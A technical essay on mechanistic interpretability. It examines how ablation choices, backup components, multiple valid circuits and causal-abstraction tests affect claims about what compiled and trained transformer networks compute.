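Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the replacement used to define the reference circuit and the one used to search for it. They describe an ablation by six choices. The examples below show that each choice can change the result in `frac_prevs`. The normal input is again `bos, x, a, c, x`, and resampled values come from `bos, a, x, c, b`.

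| Choice | Two options in `frac_prevs` | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Zero everything the embedding sends to Attn 2, or only the positions | 2/5 everywhere, or 0 everywhere |
| Component: node, edge or path | Resample the embedding itself, or only its connection to Attn 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, or no change |
| Value | Resample the positions, or zero them | No change, or 0 everywhere |
| Token positions | Zero MLP 1 at every letter, or only at the last | 0 everywhere, or 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
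| Direction | Put resampled MLP 1 values into the normal run, or normal values into the other run | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, or 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Set | Zero the circuit, or everything outside it | 0 everywhere, or no change |

In the last row, the circuit is MLP 1 and Attn 2, and the two empty layers are everything outside it. The measure of success is a choice beyond these six. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

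To see how much the choices matter in a trained model, they re-examined the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name. They measured its faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's preference for the right name that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The researchers who found the circuit had reported 87%, using mean ablation on whole components and treating each token position separately. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher values, and with position-specific connections the median was well over 100%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower values than replacing them with means, and ablating at all token positions also lowered the score. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a much higher result than calculating the percentage from the averages.

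An example from a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, shows how replacing activations with their means differs from resampling them. The model has to name an athlete's sport, with three possible answers. If researchers replace all the relevant activations with means, they remove the information about this particular athlete, and the model gets about a third right, as it would by guessing. If they resample from an athlete who plays a different sport, it gets none right, because the new activations carry a wrong answer.

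### Two reference circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues then drew up two reference circuits for each of the two compiled programs. For `frac_prevs`, the circuit for zero ablation includes the connection from the embedding to Attn 2, which the circuit for resampling omits. When the reference circuit matched the ablation used in the search, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", and that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit.

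This result shows that the reference circuit used for grading can cause a low score, but it may not fully explain the original scores. Conmy and colleagues had randomised the positions so that the connection would matter under resampling, and the shuffled example shows that it does. For SP and HISP, Miller and colleagues not only improved the reference circuit but also switched from ablating whole components to ablating connections. The switch does not affect the comparison for ACDC, which worked on connections from the start.

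Their explanation fits the scores on trained models. According to their survey, the researchers who found the three language-model circuits used means or resampled values. ACDC came closer to those circuits with resampled values than with zeros. For the compiled programs, the reference circuits were the ones that zero ablation requires, and ACDC did better with zeros.

The source program favours the larger circuit, because it contains the line `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` and an explanation that never mentions positions leaves out part of the code. But on inputs of a fixed length, the attention pattern is the same every time, so someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input can treat it as a constant without losing anything. The program describes how the model obtains the pattern, while resampling tests only what varies between inputs.

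The researcher chooses the inputs, the replacement and where to apply it, but the verdict is not arbitrary, because the weights determine the result once those choices are made. "Attn 2 cannot work without positions" and "the positions carry no information about which letters are in the input" are both true of `frac_prevs`. The two reference circuits are answers to different questions, so it is a mistake to grade an answer to one question against the circuit for the other.

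### How later studies chose their replacements

Since 2024, researchers have mostly responded by choosing one replacement in advance or repeating their tests with several replacements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark, MIB, that assigns each test input a specific comparison input. This makes different teams' results comparable, but the comparison still isn't neutral, because a component that responds only to what both inputs share will look idle.

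*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends replacing activations with their means. The researchers found that this leads to much more complete circuits than swapping in activations from another input. The position pathway in `frac_prevs` shows how that can happen, because an average over all letters exposes it and resampling does not. The researchers concede that a mean can push the network into states it would not normally reach, but they expect this to harm performance more often than it helps, which would make a circuit look worse than it is. They also ablated the parts they considered relevant and confirmed that performance collapsed. They regard using means as a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which resamples activations both inside and outside the circuit wherever the explanation predicts that the change will not matter. Their circuits had much more trouble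 passing even part of that test.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats them with means, because zero isn't inherently a neutral state for a component. It also lists a newer option, optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. This would have no effect on a component whose output is always the same, so in `frac_prevs` the factor `one` would count as idle, even though zeroing it removes the marker's score.

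The choice of replacement value does not always affect the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. In separate tests, the researchers replaced the outputs of the responsible attention heads with zeros, with means from ordinary addition, and with values specific to each problem. Each replacement reduced the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary sums to 100%. Such agreement, which also holds for MLP 1 in `frac_prevs`, makes a verdict about a component more convincing, but researchers can establish it only by trying several replacements.

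*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice also affects how often the worse of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score.

### Parts that are idle only one at a time

Changing one part at a time can miss a component that has a backup. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer to show this. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP layer combines their outputs x and y as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). Zeroing either head alone leaves the result at 1, but zeroing both gives 0.

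ACDC finds only one of the two heads in this model. It removes whichever it tests first, because the other still does the job, and then has to keep the second. Which head it keeps therefore depends on the search order. HISP finds neither head, and SP finds one along with several parts that do not belong.

Trained models contain similar backups. In GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with a name, some heads take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding them. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75 (1 is perfect), depending on whether the replacement values were zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. A ranking that also accounted for the effects of ablating heads together scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. For these heads, the choice of which heads to ablate together mattered more than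 the choice of replacement values.

Removing a component can also reveal something different from replacing its value with one from another input. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched the language model Pythia-410M for heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. They zeroed the heads and measured how much of the response disappeared. They also inserted average values from prompts with the opposite count and measured how closely the response followed. They explain that zeroing can remove a response merely by disrupting the model, and that inserted values can have an effect even when other heads would have preserved the response if these heads had been zeroed.

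The order of the symbols also mattered. When all the symbols of one kind came first, a single head achieved a removal score of 0.91 and a recovery score of 0.97, where 1 is complete. When the same symbols came last, even 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76. A researcher who tested only the first arrangement could easily dismiss heads that play a part in the second.

### A definition of "inert"

A useful definition has to state what "makes no difference" means. Let M be a model, C a part of it at a stated place, X a set of inputs and V a set of interventions on C. M_v is the model under intervention v, and d is a measure of the distance between two outputs. Then C is inert relative to X, V and a tolerance ε if

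d(M(x), M_v(x)) ≤ ε for every input x in X and every intervention v in V.

The interventions have to specify the replacement values and any other parts that change at the same time. In the model with two interchangeable heads, each head is inert if V contains only the intervention that zeroes that head alone, but not if V also includes zeroing both heads together.

Adding inputs or interventions can only make the condition for being inert harder to meet. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens:x` after MLP 1 meets it for all inputs and for every value written there, even with a tolerance of zero. MLP 2 meets it for zero, mean and resampled replacements, but not for arbitrary values. The connection that carries positions to Attn 2 is inert when positions are resampled between inputs of equal length. Setting the position dimensions to zero instead causes an error of 0.40 on the input bos, x, a, c, x, so the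 connection is inert under that intervention only if the tolerance allows an error that large.

The "for every input" condition is stricter than ACDC's rule, which compares average errors over a dataset. Suppose one test input in a hundred is bos, x, a, c, x and the rest contain no x. Zeroing MLP 1 produces an error of 0.40 on that input and none on the others, so the average error is 0.004. MLP 1 carries out the first line of the program, but with a tolerance of 0.01 it would count as inert under an average, though not under the definition above.

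## Different circuits and different programs for the same behaviour

Even when researchers agree on which parts of a network matter, they may disagree about what those parts compute. The remark that several explanations fit can describe any of three situations:

| Situation | Example | Does a network have more than one right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs compute the same function but compile to different networks | Finding duplicates in a list by sorting it, or by counting | No, the weights show which program each network runs |
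| Two circuits inside one network each reproduce its output | Two heads, either of which is enough | Yes, unless the criteria single out one circuit |
| Two programs both fit one network | Marking the letter x, or marking all other letters | Sometimes, but the programs may differ only in their labels, or the test may be too weak to separate them |

### Three programs for the fraction of x

`frac_prevs` marks each x with a 1 and averages the marks. A programmer could also mark all the other letters and subtract their share from one:

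```
not_x = (tokens != "x")
frac_not_x = aggregate(prevs, not_x)
frac_prevs = 1 - frac_not_x
```

Another program could calculate the share of every letter in the vocabulary and only then pick out the share of x. At the letter c in `bos, x, a, c, x`, all three programs return 1/3:

| Program | Marks for x, a and c | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | None |
| Complement | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1 − 2/3 |
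| All shares | A separate set for each letter | a: 1/3, b: 0, c: 1/3, x: 1/3 | Take the share of x |

The three programs are functionally equivalent because they give the same output on every allowed input, but their intermediate values differ, so they are not equivalent step by step.

Tracr compiles the complement program to different weights, with the subtraction in MLP 2, which is idle in the `frac_prevs` model. If the program subtracted before averaging, Tracr would produce the same weights as for `frac_prevs`, because it merges successive elementwise steps. But the complement program also fits the `frac_prevs` model if a researcher reads a 1 in the `is_x` dimension as a 0 for `not_x`, and a value v after Attn 2 as 1 − v for `frac_not_x`.

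An interchange intervention confirms this. On the input `bos, a, x, c, b`, `not_x` is 1, 0, 1, 1. If the researcher inserts these values into the complement program's run on `bos, x, a, c, x`, the program returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The original network returns the same numbers after the corresponding change to `is_x`. A scorer who rejects "it averages the letters that are not x" is therefore enforcing a naming convention. However, an explanation that places the subtraction in MLP 2 is wrong, because MLP 2 does nothing in this network.

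The weights do not implement the all-shares program. That program needs the share of the letter a, which at c is 1/3 for the input `bos, x, a, c, x` and 0 for `bos, x, b, c, x`. After Attn 2, the residual vector at c is the same for both inputs. It contains the letter c, position 2, the constant 1, an `is_x` of 0 and a `frac_prevs` of 1/3. The share of a cannot be recovered from that vector, so a method that reports the all-shares program is wrong, even though the program predicts every output correctly.

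A researcher could build a network that computes the shares of all four letters and outputs only the share of x. Each letter is a one-hot vector, so a head that averages the token dimensions gets all four shares at once, and an MLP layer can then copy the one for x to the output. Tracr does not offer this construction because, according to Lindner and colleagues, its heads can copy a categorical variable only if they never attend to more than one token. Writing the four shares as separate numerical variables would not help, because Tracr would discard the three unused ones and compile `frac_prevs` again.

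### Equal behaviour in different networks

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two noisy networks whose outputs, at a chosen delay, have exactly the same probabilities for every input. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, and the other is a chain with no feedback. No number of experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay can tell them apart. A researcher who also records one unit inside the network gets odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces the number of trials to about four.

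The same study trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each network had six hidden units and read six-bit sequences. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find which units carried the parity, the researchers let a network read three bits, then replaced the values of some hidden units with their values from a run on three other bits. The network then read three more bits. If the replaced units carried the parity, the output should be the same as if the network had read the other three bits first. The researchers tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and looked for the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

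These sizes depend partly on the threshold. As one network trained, its best set of three units rose above the 90% threshold, so the circuit size fell from four to three while accuracy stayed at 100%. The sizes also concern where a network stores the parity, and two units in one network could carry out the same program as three in another. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour does not determine the circuit, but it does not show that the networks run different algorithms.

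Variation between networks does not make any single network ambiguous either. He and colleagues also used the task of completing a sentence with the right name to test GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in random seed. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer and the other five models needed two. In each of those five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient.

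Networks can also differ measurably when their programs use different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* has six RASP programs for detecting permutations. Four sort the list and compare it with the numbers from 1 to 10 in order, and two count to find duplicates. Congruity, a score for how well activations match across networks, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A benchmark can therefore fairly penalise a method that mistakes sorting for counting.

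### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways. The first began with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork with everything else removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. In each of these perfect circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate so that the gates agreed with the activations from layer to layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

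In the second search, the researchers chose two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then looked for neurons that could implement each gate. They counted a mapping between gates and neurons as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. After they dropped mappings contained in others, 159 perfect mappings remained, with some for each algorithm.

The researchers' list of 24 interpretations for one circuit, from another XOR network, shows how the numbers get so large. One neuron in its first layer has a low activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when only one is, and the highest when neither is. A logic gate has only two values, so an interpreter has to divide this range somewhere:

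- A cut below the middle values makes the neuron a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1.
- A cut above them makes it a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

Another neuron in the same layer can also be read as either NAND or NOR. In half of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron is NAND and the other is NOR, and in the other half this is reversed. The weights and outputs are the same in all 24.

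Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that only swap 0 and 1, so relabellings like `not_x` do not inflate the number of circuit interpretations. Some of the algorithms they found are still closely related. In this second network, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, and all four compute it as "at least one input is 1, but not both". One formula combines a gate for each of these two conditions. Another uses the negations of the two gates, on the same neurons, and the other two formulas add a redundant step.

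It remains unclear where the network computes "at least one input is 1", because either of two neurons can stand for it. The total number of explanations is therefore larger than the number of different ideas that fit the network, but a researcher who reports only one assignment of gates to neurons still leaves out others that pass the same test.

### Larger networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

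In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of explanations rose steeply with network size. It could have fallen, because a larger network might leave more of itself unused. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

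Training a network on several tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The researchers trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected that a network trained on several tasks would use its activations more efficiently, with a smaller part of the network serving each task.

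They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three of three neurons. They could not search the whole network exhaustively, so they searched only from the first three-neuron layer to the output, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced that part's results. Adding the intact earlier layers to each of these gives a circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits. A larger network and more realistic data do not remove the ambiguity, although the part they searched was as small as the toy networks.

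### Many circuits in one language model

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits for a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a prompt such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of model and condition, and obtained 75 circuits.

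The circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger. But the connections found for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Comparing only the circuits' connections could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, and the researchers conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits.

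Their tests can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different groups of components for the two rules. The same procedure found different circuits for the two rules, and these circuits functioned differently. For the copying task, the procedure could still have missed very small differences between the bands, differences between token positions, or differences between features inside a component.

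A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on how the researchers scored it. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections ACDC had chosen, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found 15 circuits for each model. A benchmark that used one of them as its reference answer would penalise the other 14 for their different connections, even though they do the same job. These circuits reproduce the model's behaviour only approximately, unlike the perfect circuits in the XOR network, so some of their differences may come from ACDC's search rather than from real alternatives in the model.

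### Does the same happen in compiled models?

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, so the fact that compiled models are untrained is little reason to expect a single explanation for them. Training networks to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each could be located. Compiled models are also sparse, however, so these results may not apply to them.

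The way Tracr arranges a calculation does more to narrow down the circuit. `frac_prevs` has four layers, which gives 16 possible choices of which layers to keep. Four of these reproduce the output on every input. They all keep the two working layers, MLP 1 and Attn 2, and differ only in which idle layers they also keep. By the criterion that Méloux and colleagues used, all four are perfect circuits, but only one is the smallest, the one with just the working layers. In the XOR networks, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

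The gates are also less ambiguous. After MLP 1, `is_x` is always 0 or 1, with no middle value that an interpreter could assign to either side, so only one yes-or-no reading fits, apart from swapping the two labels. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, which rules out the kind of sharing that let two neurons in the XOR network exchange roles.

A sparse, hand-built network can still have several equally good circuits if it contains a backup. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with two interchangeable heads, and it has two circuits tied for smallest under zero ablation. A reference answer that lists only one head is incomplete, and a method that finds the other is not wrong. Whether a compiled model is ambiguous therefore depends on its program and on how the compiler lays that program out, so people who build benchmarks have to check each model for ambiguity.

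### When are two algorithms the same?

The complement program and `frac_prevs` seem to be the same algorithm with different labels, while the all-shares program seems to be a different one. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would determine whether two programs express the same one. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists.

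One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. For 12 and 30, the two versions go through these pairs:

| Version | Pairs of numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Division | (12, 30), (6, 12) | 6 |
| Subtraction | (12, 30), (12, 18), (12, 6), (6, 6) | 6 |

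Most mathematicians call both the subtraction and division versions the Euclidean algorithm, although their steps differ and subtraction is slower. Both versions can become the same program on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly. Tracr can also remove differences between programs when it merges elementwise steps.

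Blass and colleagues reject step-by-step equivalence as a general answer because it separates programs that people reasonably regard as the same, including programs that differ only in variable names. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defends such a criterion and defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the records of a program's steps. Under this definition, two differently written programs that both return a yes-or-no value unchanged express the same algorithm. But a trace that includes intermediate values would separate `frac_prevs` from its complement, because one has the value 1/3 at the letter c and the other has 2/3.

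Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding one program's output into another. One stores the whole intermediate result, and the other recalculates each character when it is needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with a small device may have to treat them as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory can ignore the difference.

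Even a single judge with a fixed purpose can find it hard to decide whether two programs use the same algorithm. Suppose someone sorts a pile of exam papers by dividing it into stacks of about s papers, sorting each stack by insertion and then merging the stacks. If s is 1, this is mergesort, and if s is as large as the pile, it is insertion sort. Raising s by one hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such steps turn mergesort into insertion sort.

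*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A series of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the function of every program it could be applied to. Each series is scored by the complexity of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the lowest score any series can achieve.

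The distance counts only the hardest step, so small steps do not add up, and any cutoff divides programs into separate groups. But a cutoff loose enough to allow "raise s by one" puts mergesort, insertion sort and every program between them in the same group. The distance is also impractical as a score. Doubrovinski proves that no algorithm can estimate it to within a constant factor for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, though a compiled model accepts only finitely many.

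### The same dispute about trained networks

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 59. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle, and earlier work had described two circuits for adding them. The "Clock" adds the two angles, so the result stays on the circle. The "Pizza" adds the points as vectors, which usually puts the result off the circle. The length of the Pizza's result depends on the difference between a and b, and equals 2|cos(πf(a − b)/59)|, where f is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle.

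*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats both as versions of one abstract algorithm, which combines several groups of likely answers until only the right one stands out. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue.

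Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and Pizza circuits differ. They examined a published network that supposedly ran the Clock and found that its first-layer neurons formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

McCracken and colleagues say that the algorithms are the same because they choose a description general enough to cover both circuits, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base the same conclusion on a claim about the networks' activations that measurements could refute.

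### A line between relabelling and real difference

A more limited rule is possible for compiled models. Two programs differ only in their labels if a reversible translation turns each variable of one into a variable of the other, and if every pair of matching interventions gives the same output. `frac_prevs` and its complement meet this rule because subtracting either from 1 gives the other. The all-shares program does not, because a single average does not determine four shares.

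This rule avoids the problem with the stacks of exam papers, since a series of exact, reversible translations is itself exact and reversible. The problem returns if a test requires only approximate agreement, such as agreement on 90% of interventions, because small mismatches can then accumulate from one program to the next.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a related rule, treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Under both rules, whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on which translations a researcher permits. If a translation may not turn 0 into 1, even `not_x` and `is_x` count as different.

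Sorting programs are harder to classify. Some of those for permutation detection sort upwards and others sort downwards, and the study treats them as different interpretations. Blass and colleagues point out that someone could equally call upward and downward sorting one algorithm with its output in a different format. The two sorted lists are relabellings of each other if a map may match the first position with the last, but not if every variable has to stay at its own position.

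## The causal test for whether a program describes a network

The rule for telling a relabelling from a real difference compares two programs. Comparing a program with a network is harder, because even a small network has hundreds of activations and the program has only a few variables. The standard method is causal abstraction, which says that a program describes a network if changing one of the program's variables always has the same result as making the matching change inside the network.

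### The program and the network as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both algorithms and neural networks as causal models.

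For inputs of four letters, `frac_prevs` has twelve variables, three for each position i from 0 to 3:

- T_i is the letter.
- X_i is the mark `is_x`, which is 1 if T_i is x and 0 otherwise.
- F_i is the output, (X_0 + … + X_i) / (i + 1).

The selector `prevs` is the same for every input of this length, so it can be part of the mechanism of F_i. Giving the model an input is also an intervention, which sets the four letters.

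In the network, every activation is a variable, and the weights provide the mechanisms. The residual stream alone has 350 variables, because it has 14 dimensions at each of five positions, counted after the embedding and after each of the four layers.

### The alignment map

An alignment map gives each program variable its own group of activations and a rule for translating those activations into a value of the variable. The compiler's labels supply a map for `frac_prevs`:

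| Program variable | Activations | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| T_i | The token dimensions at letter i, after the embedding | The letter whose dimension is 1 |
| X_i | The `is_x` dimension at letter i, after MLP 1 | The same number |
| F_i | The `frac_prevs` dimension at letter i, after MLP 2 | The nearest possible fraction |
| None | Everything else | None |

The translation for F_i has to round because the attention weights are only very close to those of an exact average, as Lindner and colleagues note.

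The map also determines which interventions on the network match changes to the program. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), an intervention that fixes some activations matches a change to the program if the map translates the network states still possible after the intervention into exactly the program states still possible after the change. Setting the `is_x` dimension to 0 at the first letter matches setting X_0 to 0. Setting only `tokens:x` to 0 there matches no change to the program, because the letter could still be a, b or c, and no single value of T_0 covers all three.

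### Two routes to the same result

Let N(i) be the network's activations under an intervention i, and P(j) the program's values under an intervention j. The function τ translates activations into program values, and ω translates interventions. The program P is an abstraction of the network N if

τ(N(i)) = P(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the program.

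How much the equation proves depends on which interventions are allowed and who chooses ω. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with two models, each with two yes-or-no variables. In one model the second variable copies the first, and in the other the two are independent. Suppose a researcher may set only the first variable in the copying model, and in the other model may only set both variables to the same value. If the researcher can also choose ω freely, the equation holds in both directions, although only one of the models contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a series of stricter relations:

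| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The equation holds for some choice of ω |
| Abstraction | ω follows from τ, and every program state corresponds to some network state |
| Strong abstraction | Every possible intervention on the program has a match in the network |
| Constructive abstraction | In addition, each program variable has its own separate group of activations |

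They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive.

Most tests of neural networks use the constructive form, which gives each variable a separate group of activations, but this does not suit every network. In a compiled model with a rotated residual stream, for example, `is_x` shares its dimensions with other variables. Geiger and colleagues first translate the network into new coordinates with a reversible function, such as a rotation, and then assign the new dimensions to variables. How much freedom to allow in that translation is a separate problem, because a flexible enough function can make a wrong program fit.

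All four relations are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relax them by measuring the distance between the two sides of the equation and taking the largest distance over all allowed interventions and inputs. A program is an approximate abstraction if this distance is below a chosen limit, and an exact one if it is zero. Without rounding, `frac_prevs` would be an approximate abstraction of its compiled model with a largest error of about 2 × 10⁻²². Geiger and colleagues allow other ways to summarize the distances, including an average over a chosen distribution of interventions.

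### Checking `frac_prevs` by hand

In the input `bos, x, a, c, x`, we can replace the first letter's mark with the one from `bos, a, x, c, x`, where the first letter is an `a`.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks before the change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marks after the change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program's output | 0/1 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 1/4 |
| Network's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

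In the network, the researcher lets MLP 1 write its marks and then overwrites the first one with 0. This does not change Attn 2's attention pattern, which depends on the positions and the bos marker. At the first three letters, Attn 2 averages only zeros. At the last letter it averages 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives 1/4, and MLP 2 adds nothing. Before rounding, the first three outputs are not exactly 0, because the earlier positions still give a little attention to the last letter's mark of 1, but they are all below 10⁻⁴³.

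The check extends to every possible change to the marks. Four marks have only 16 combinations, and each combination occurs on some real input. For example, `bos, a, a, c, x` also produces 0, 0, 0, 1. Both the program and Attn 2 compute the output from the marks alone, so 16 comparisons are enough.

A single match between the program and the network is weak evidence because it can be a coincidence. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by first adding x and y and then adding z. They run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the part thought to hold x + y with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. The same replacement in the program gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If that part of the network actually held y + z, the network would return 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With 4, 5, 7 as the second input, the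 program would still return 12, but the network would return 13. The paper's condition rules out such coincidences by requiring a match for every pair of inputs.

They also contrast the method with probes, which can find information that a network never uses. Someone could likewise mistake unused information for part of the network's computation by aligning `is_x` with `tokens:x` after MLP 1. Replacing that value at the first letter leaves the network's output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, but the same replacement in the program changes its output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

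### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers usually report how often the outputs match. Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as

IIA = E_i [ 1 if out(τ(N(i))) = out(P(ω(i))), otherwise 0 ],

where E_i is the average over interventions drawn from a chosen distribution and "out" keeps only the output variables. If the replacement values always come from the same input as the run itself, nothing changes and the measure is simply how often program and network agree on ordinary inputs.

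With the compiler's alignment, `frac_prevs` scores 1. The mistaken alignment with `tokens:x`, a dimension that plays no part in the calculation, still scores 62.5% if the four letters are equally common and the researcher replaces only the first mark. The network ignores the change, so it agrees with the program whenever both inputs have the same first mark, which happens with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. If the researcher replaces all four marks together, the score falls to 0.625⁴, or about 15%, and if the test includes only pairs with different first marks, it falls to 0. An accuracy of 60% or 70% therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what an irrelevant part of the network would score. By the worst-case measure, the mistaken alignment has the largest possible error, because the program and the network can differ by 1 at the first letter.

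The accuracy also measures only the output. Suppose someone claims that the `is_x` dimension stores which letter is present, and that a later step checks whether it is x. On the input `bos, x, a, c, x`, replacing the first letter with b in the claimed program gives 0, 0, 0, 1/4, and so does the matching swap in the network. All other swaps agree too, so the claim scores 1. It is still false, because the dimension contains 0 for a, b and c. The claim fails the full definition because the alignment map would have to translate the same 0 into three different letters. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails whenever two inputs produce the same activation but need different translations. Researchers therefore have to check for such inputs as well as count matching outputs.

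### Why a compiled model passes

In a compiled model, only one block writes to each variable's dimensions. If a researcher overwrites a variable with another of its possible values, the later blocks compute from that value what the later lines of the program would. This holds at every layer, so no experiment is needed to show that a compiled model passes the test, as long as the interventions only set labeled variables.

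The argument covers only the program as Tracr compiles it, without steps the compiler merged away, and only if the compiled model gives the right outputs.

Geiger and colleagues built a similar case by hand. Their network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. The program checks each pair and then compares the two answers. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while taking the two intermediate answers from two others. They designed the weights so that the network and the program would agree on all of these runs, and confirmed with code that they do.

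Passing the test shows that the source program is a correct description of the compiled model. It does not show that the program is the only correct description, because the test checks one program and one alignment map at a time, without comparing them with alternatives. The complement program, which differs only in its labels, passes on the same weights, and so does a coarser program that goes straight from the letters to the fractions without marks.

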